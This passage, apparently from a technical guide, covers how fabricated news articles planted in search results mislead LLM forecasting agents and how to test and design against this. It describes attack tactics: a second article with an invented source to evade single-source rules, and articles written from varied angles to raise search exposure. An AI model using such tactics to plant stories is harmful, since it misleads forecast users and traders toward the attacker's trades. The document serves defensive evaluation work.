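The rule would also have helped with the tariff rumours that Karkar and Chopra describe. Headlines moved a model's forecast from 15% to 65%, and keeping half of the change in log-odds would have stopped it at 36%, on the correct side of 50%.

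Murphy tested a rule that shrinks forecasts towards 50% when separate runs disagree, but tuning set the shrinkage to zero. For rare events, shrinking towards 50% moves forecasts in the wrong direction. If every run has read the same false article, the runs may also agree, and the rule would then not correct the error.

An attacker can evade a single-source rule by publishing a second article with a different invented source. The system could instead reduce w less steeply, for example to 0.5 for one original account and 0.7 for two, and count all the sources it can't trace as one source. Both versions require the summaries to keep the name of the original source.

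### Giving the supervisor limited power

A supervisor model that checks the agents' work could apply this rule. Zhang and Stadie found that 77% of the agents' forecasts in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster relied on the fabricated event, and that only the supervisor considered sourcing. But the supervisor could replace the forecast only when it was highly confident, so the sourcing problems it flagged rarely changed the result.

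Murphy, like Alur and colleagues, found that a model free to combine the forecasts did worse than a plain average. A safer design would restrict the supervisor to moving a forecast towards the base rate, by an amount fixed in advance. In Zhang and Stadie's test, this limit would have blocked any change towards the fabricated article's claim that also moved the forecast away from the base rate.

The rule should be triggered by a count of original accounts, because models are poor judges of whether news is suspicious. A rule triggered when the supervisor mentions thin sourcing would miss most planted articles, and one triggered by a verdict of "fabricated" would shrink many sound forecasts. Requiring the supervisor to list the original source of each important claim would avoid relying on either judgment. None of these studies tested such a rule.

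### True scoops and market prices

Shrinkage delays the response to true scoops. If nobody could have planted the newsletter's story (f = 0), the correct forecast is 70%. Publishing 22% instead of 60% would then worsen the expected Brier score by 0.22, more than twice the improvement from the rule when the correct forecast is 29%. The loss lasts until a second source confirms the story, which may happen after the deadline. Elon Musk's announcement of Grok 4 would also have triggered the rule, although Musk controlled the release. Exempting statements by people who control the outcome would help, provided the system can verify that the statements are theirs.

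A market price is often a better anchor than a base rate because it includes current information. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on actively traded markets in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. If that conclusion is right, a forecaster loses little by staying close to the price. But Alur and colleagues found that combining their system's forecasts with market prices beat the prices alone, so models sometimes do add information. River Markets describes a test on markets about what company executives will mention, in which the best mixture weighted the market at 70% and the model at 30%.

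Traders read the same news, however, so combining the model's forecast with the market price can count a story twice, once through the model and once through the traders. Suppose the newsletter's story has already pushed the market price from 5% to 30%. Moving halfway in log-odds from 30% to the model's 60% gives 45%, while moving halfway from the original 5% gives 22%.

Using the price from just before the story avoids this, but it discards whatever traders have since learned, including any reason to think the story is false. A system could record both prices and use the later one only if traders seem to know something beyond the story, but that is hard to tell from a price. The anchor is weakest in markets with little trading, where someone who plants a story can also move the price cheaply.

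## How to test whether a forecaster resists misleading news

A builder who adds a filter or a weighting rule needs to know whether the forecaster now weighs doubtful news better or just reacts less to all news. The usual accuracy score can't show which, because false reports affect few of the questions in an ordinary test. The builder has to add false reports to the test and compare forecasts on the same question with and without them.

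### The runs to compare

Suppose the test article falsely reports that the airline's banks have refused to extend its loan. A full test runs the forecaster on the airline question at least five times, keeping the model, prompts, date and other articles the same.

| Run | What the tester adds | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | The starting forecast, p₀ |
| Repeat | Nothing | The noise floor |
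| Placebo | A neutral article about the airline, equally long | The effect of more text on the topic |
| False report | The invented refusal | The forecast after false news, p₁ |
| True report | A genuine article that matters as much to the question | The response to real news |

Comparing fabricated articles with placebo articles, which are meant to favour neither outcome, can change a test's conclusion. In Lu and Zhang's looser system, five fabricated articles for yes raised forecasts by 21.5 percentage points, while five for no lowered them by only 9.7. But placebo articles alone raised forecasts by 3.6 points. Measured against that baseline, the effects were 17.9 and 13.3 points, so more than half of the apparent difference came from adding text. People who don't know the purpose of the test should read each placebo and say which outcome it favours, because a supposedly neutral article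 can easily contain evidence for one side.

The true report is the hardest article to choose, since it should be as specific and important as the false one. A tester could look for past questions where a genuine article reported a decisive fact, remove all other coverage of that fact from the archive, and save the article for this run. A writer would then write a false article of the same type about a comparable company. Readers would estimate how far each article should move a forecast if it were true, and the tester would keep only the pairs with similar estimates. Neither of the two main studies of fabricated news matched its articles this way.

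Each added article should also appear in the same position in the search results. Lu and Zhang's forecasts moved by 26 points when a fabricated article ranked first, but by 8 when the highest-ranked fabricated article was seventh or lower. The tester should fix each article's direction, the measures and the rules for judging them before the first run, as Zhang and Stadie did.

### Forced reading and the system's own search

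The tester can put the article directly into the text the model reads, or add it to the archive and let the system search. Forced reading measures how the model responds to the article. A search test also includes the chance that the system never finds it. If e is exposure, the overall reversal rate is:

R = e × R(read) + (1 − e) × R(not read)

In Zhang and Stadie's best single-search system, 76% of opposed stock forecasts reversed when the search returned the article and 20% reversed when it did not. The search returned the article in 15% of runs, which gives an overall reversal rate of about 28%. About 60% of those reversals would have come from runs in which the system never read the article, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the article's effect unless the tester also reports how often the search returned it.

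Exposure depends heavily on the search tool. The other four single-search systems found the article in only 2–4% of runs. Exposure also depends on how varied the attacker's articles are. Four articles that described the same invented event from one angle produced no more exposure than a single article (25%), but four that covered it from different angles (earnings, industry, share price and the economy) raised exposure to 59%. A test with one article may therefore understate a system's exposure to a more determined attacker. For systems with several agents, the tester should record how many read the article, since one exposed agent out of ten matters much less than six.

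### Measures and margins of error

Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let s be 1 if the article supports yes and −1 if it supports no. The main measures are:

- signed shift = s × (p₁ − p₀)
- reversal rate = opposed forecasts that moved to the article's side / all opposed forecasts
- exposure = runs in which the article reached the model's reading / all runs
- change in Brier score = average of (p₁ − y)² − (p₀ − y)²
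- change in ECE = ECE after the article − ECE before it

If a false story raises the forecast probability that the airline will fail from 5% to 60%, and the airline survives, the signed shift is 55 percentage points and the Brier score rises by about 0.36.

Some forecasts that opposed the article were on that side of 50% by chance, and would switch sides in a repeat run. The noise floor must therefore use the same selection and count how many of the clean forecasts that opposed the article switch sides in the repeat run.

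Measuring ECE reliably takes many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have some error by chance. With forecasts spread evenly over ten groups, that chance level is about 1/√N for N questions, or 0.10 for 100 questions. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight models on 287 questions, for which the chance level is about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's ECE was 0.058, so it may have been almost perfectly calibrated, while Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110.

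Margins of error should treat questions, not individual forecasts, as independent, because forecasts on the same question share an article and the surrounding news. Zhang and Stadie's 82% reversal rate on stocks came from 1,440 forecasts on only 163 questions. To calculate its margin of error, they drew questions at random with replacement, kept every forecast on each question drawn, recalculated the rate, and repeated this many times. This gave a 95% range of 78% to 86%. Treating all 1,440 forecasts as independent would have given 80% to 84%, a range about half as wide.

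### How an average can hide the harm

Fabricated articles barely changed the average accuracy of Zhang and Stadie's stock forecasts, but they changed which forecasts were right.

| Stock questions | Right direction without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| Article's direction proved wrong (87) | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction proved right (96) | 46% | 86% |

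The articles' directions were right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Anyone who traded on these forecasts would have made the trades the attacker wanted. On the share questions from ForecastBench, accuracy likewise fell by 25 points when the article's direction was wrong and rose by 29 when it was right.

This split follows almost entirely from the rates at which forecasts moved. When the article was right, the 46% of forecasts that were already correct agreed with it, and about 90% of such forecasts kept agreeing. About 82% of the other 54% reversed, so the share that ended up correct was 0.46 × 0.90 + 0.54 × 0.82, or about 86%. Any forecaster that responds strongly to an article will show a similar split, even if its response is reasonable.

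Average accuracy stayed flat because the forecasts made without the misleading article were no better than coin tosses. If a forecaster that was normally right 80% of the time had changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen to about 52%. Testers should therefore use questions on which the forecaster has some skill, and also split the results by the article's direction.

A bias in the starting forecasts can also hide harm. In Lu and Zhang's looser system, five false articles for no reversed 62% of the forecasts they opposed, yet the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217. If every forecast moves by d, the change in the Brier score is:

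d² + 2d × (average forecast − share of events that happened)

The looser system's average forecast was 0.49, but only 15% of the events happened. Articles supporting "no" lowered its forecasts by 0.097 on average. Lowering every forecast by exactly that amount would have improved the score by 0.057, but the actual improvement was 0.033 because some forecasts moved much more than others. Articles supporting "yes" raised its forecasts by 0.215 on average. According to the formula, raising every forecast by that amount would worsen the score by 0.19, close to the actual 0.20.

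A tester who used only false articles arguing for "no" could conclude from the Brier score that false news improved the system's forecasts. Testers can avoid this by randomly assigning whether each article argues for "yes" or "no" and reporting the results for each direction separately.

### Resistance and response on one chart

A robustness score needs to be reported alongside the forecaster's response to true reports. The clearest way to show both is a chart with one point for each forecaster. The horizontal axis shows the average signed shift after true reports, and the vertical axis shows the same average after false ones, both measured relative to the placebo. A forecaster that can't tell true reports from false ones falls on the diagonal. A useful new filter moves the point below the diagonal, whereas one that moves it along the diagonal towards zero has only made the system less responsive.

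Which forecaster is better depends on how common false reports are. Suppose an event has a 50% chance after a true report and a 5% chance after a false one. The table shows how much each forecaster's expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who always knows which reports are false.

| Forecaster | Forecast after a true report | After a false report | Extra Brier score if 1% of reports are false | If 10% are | If 50% are |
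|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all reports | 5% | 5% | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.101 |
| Believes all reports | 50% | 50% | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.101 |
| Partly tells them apart | 40% | 15% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If only 1% of reports are false, a system that believes every report forecasts better than one that can sometimes recognise false reports but also discounts true ones. The more sceptical system would do better on questions where somebody has a strong motive to plant stories.

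Tests of news chatbots support measuring both how well a forecaster spots false premises and how well it finds the right information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the model best at spotting false premises in questions caught 80% of them but ranked second in accuracy on those questions. The most accurate model caught just 59% but was better at finding the right information.

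Tests on ordinary news can also count both the questions where search helps and those where it hurts. Wang and colleagues averaged each question's Brier score across their eight models and compared it with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. With search, the average fell from above 0.25 to below it on 41 questions and rose from below to above it on 11. On one of those 11, several models relied on a launch date relayed on social media rather than a newer official statement. Reporting only the average gain from search would have hidden these 11 questions.

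### A proposed graded test

The tests so far measure whether a forecast moved, but not whether it moved by the right amount. The following proposed design is meant to measure that, but nobody has validated it. The tester tells the forecaster how reliable a source is, varies the number of copies of its report and whether another source disagrees, and compares each forecast with the answer from Bayes' theorem.

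For the airline, the prompt would give the 5% base rate, the newsletter's usual hit rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (2%), and the chance that somebody planted the story.

| What the forecaster reads | Log likelihood ratio | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One warning, no chance that it was planted | 3.8 | 70% |
| One warning, 10% chance | 2.0 | 29% |
| One warning, 30% chance | 1.1 | 13% |
| One warning from a source that warns equally often about survivors | 0 | 5% |
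| Two independent warnings, 10% chance each | 4.1 | 76% |
| Two copies of one warning, 10% chance | 2.0 | 29% |
| One warning and an equally reliable contrary report | 0 | 5% |

The tester then fits a line through the results from many such questions:

change in log odds = α + β × log likelihood ratio

A perfect forecaster has α = 0 and β = 1. If β is 0.5, the forecaster responds to reliability only half as strongly as it should. If it treats every article as having a likelihood ratio of 3, whatever the source, α is 1.1 and β is 0. The tester should also compare the rows for copies and independent warnings, because a forecaster could double count copies and still fit well overall.

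Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the tester has to limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%. A model may also do well simply because the prompt contains all the numbers for the formula. A second version of the test should replace those numbers with clues from real articles, such as an anonymous source or a news agency's credit line. That version has no exact correct forecast, but two reports from separate lenders should still move the forecast further than two reprints of the same report.

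### Consistency checks that need no outcome

The graded test can run before anyone knows whether the airline will fail. So can checks of whether a forecaster's answers obey the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) uses ten such rules, including these four:

| Rule | What it requires for the airline |
|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that it will file and that it will not add up to 1 |
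| Consequence | The chance of filing by December is no higher than the chance of filing by March |
| Conditional probability | The chance that the banks refuse, times the chance of filing if they do, equals the chance of both |
| Expected evidence | Today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts with and without some new fact, weighted by the chance of each |

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If p is the forecast that the airline will file and q the forecast that it will not, the violation is:

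V = −2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. The airline forecasts of 29% and 60% give 0.013, so they also fail.

The expected-evidence rule is the most useful one for news. Before the newsletter publishes anything, a tester can ask the model how likely the newsletter is to print a warning, and what the model would forecast with and without one. With a 5% base rate and a 10% chance of planting, a warning has a 16% chance of appearing. The forecast should be 29% if it appears and 0.5% if it does not, which gives a weighted average of 5%. A forecaster that would raise its forecast after a warning must therefore lower it slightly if none comes. If the model would jump to 60% after a warning but stay at 5% without one, its average is about 14%, so either its current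 5% is too low or its planned reaction is too strong.

Consistency is a limited guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested up to 14 forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which searched for news. Violations of the conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For violations of the expected-evidence rule, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11 (a second measure of violation gave 0.77 and 0.06). Forcing a forecaster to obey some rules did not reliably make it more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and expected-evidence checks.

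A related check uses forecasts the system has already made. A Bayesian forecaster's expected future forecast always equals its present one, a property that statisticians call a martingale. If a forecast of 30% predictably rises next week, it should be higher now. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by fitting a line to past updates:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × earlier forecast

The slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model's updates reinforce its earlier forecasts. A negative slope suggests that earlier forecasts were too extreme.

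Random noise also produces a negative slope, because a forecast that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns of this problem. If true opinions vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and each forecast has 5 points of noise, a rational updater will have a slope of about −0.06. To avoid this, the tester can do the clean run twice, using one run as the earlier forecast in the formula and the other to calculate the change.

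None of these checks can detect a false article. A model misled by a false report of a loan refusal may still revise all its related forecasts consistently. The martingale rule applies only to news as it normally arrives, so it doesn't hold for articles a tester wrote to push forecasts one way.

### Leaks in tests on past questions

Most testers don't want to wait months for outcomes, so they use past questions and restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that search engines' date filters do this badly. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set Google's filter to the day each question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. A language model graded the pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak,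 and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

A low leak rate per page is therefore not very reassuring. At the AIA Forecaster's estimated rate of 1.65%, a search that returned 100 pages would have an 81% chance of including at least one leak if leaks were independent.

Some pages leaked later information because their publishers had updated them. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and an article from 2016 had a newer headline in its sidebar. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal outcomes. A timeline of US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which implied that there had been none by 2024.

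On 93 questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with major leaks. Leaks would probably improve scores less in an ordinary test, because every question here had a page that gave the answer and the model read the leaky pages without the clean ones.

Leaks are especially harmful in a test of misleading news. If one page reveals that the airline survived, the forecaster will reject the false insolvency report and may seem more sceptical than it is. Misleading news that was online at the time may also have since disappeared. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that an article may have contradicted the eventual outcome before its publisher updated it. A filter that removes the updated article also leaves the forecaster without the original misleading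 version.

Their paper describes other leaks that date filters cannot stop:

- **Choice of questions.** If a test includes only resolved questions, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" must have resolved early, so the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the set that Halawi and colleagues used had this problem.
- **Search ranking.** A search for "Wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.
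- **Training data.** GPT-4o had a stated training cutoff of October 2023. When told that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting in the middle of that month, though it may have guessed from earlier reports.

Researchers have begun to measure leaks from training data as well. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, adjusts for difficulty, and estimates how much leakage inflates the score on the earlier questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's written reasons into separate claims and checks when each became public. Using only events from after the model's release is simpler when testing how it handles false news.

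### Frozen archives, replays and live questions

Testers can avoid most search leaks by saving the news in advance. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a crawler had collected it, because the publishers' dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. None of the 10,000 retrieved articles they checked was from after the cutoff. A saved archive also lets the tester add one article and keep everything else the same, but it leaves out whatever the crawler missed.

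Wang and colleagues combined an archive of 20 million news pages with live web search. A separate model checked the web pages for information from after the forecast date and withheld 16% of them. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the accuracy improvement that the two sources produced together, so testers lose little accuracy on average by avoiding the live web. The loss was greater for questions about technology, health and culture, where company and regulator websites often had the decisive facts.

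The model that screens out leaked answers should not be given the outcome. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the filter was given the answer to each question and removed pages that revealed it. This cut five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100, which shows how much they had relied on leaks. But such a filter can also remove legitimate early reports that point to the right answer while keeping those that point to the wrong one. The remaining news would then be more misleading than the news a forecaster faced at the time. Wang and colleagues' screening model was given neither the question nor its answer.

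All of these tests normally use a single forecast, so they can't show whether a forecaster recovers from a false story. Replaying the news over time can show this. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) released news to AI agents one day at a time, from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026. The agents could search 7.4 million articles and revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they chose.

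The results suggest that recovery may be slow. When Goel and colleagues started five models from the weakest model's forecasts, none improved enough to match the score for making no forecast, although most had done better when they started from their own forecasts. GPT-5.5 answered 24.8% of questions correctly when it updated day by day, and 31.2% when it started fresh on each question the day before the question resolved. Agents also sometimes treated their own earlier notes as fact, so a false story that reached those notes might keep affecting forecasts after it was corrected.

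Goel and colleagues did not plant false stories, but a tester could add one to such a replay on Monday and a correction on Thursday. The tester would then run the replay again with neither article and compare the two forecasts for Friday. The difference would be the lasting damage. Comparing Friday's forecast with Monday's would be wrong, because genuine news may have moved the forecast in the meantime.

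| Setting | Time to a result | Risk of leaks | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-filtered web search | Immediate | High | Early debugging only |
| Frozen archive | Immediate | Low, if events are later than the model's training | Comparing false, true and placebo articles |
| Day-by-day replay | Immediate, but costly to run | Low, on the same condition | Recovery after a correction |
| Live questions | Weeks or months | None | Final check of a finished system |

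To run a controlled test on a live question, the tester can add a false article to a private copy of the search results, run the system with and without it, and score both forecasts when the question resolves. This avoids publishing false news, and whoever writes the article can't know the outcome. But the test leaves out how others would react to the article, unless the tester writes those reactions too. If a false story about an airline were published, the airline's banks might deny it within hours, or a dozen websites might reprint it.
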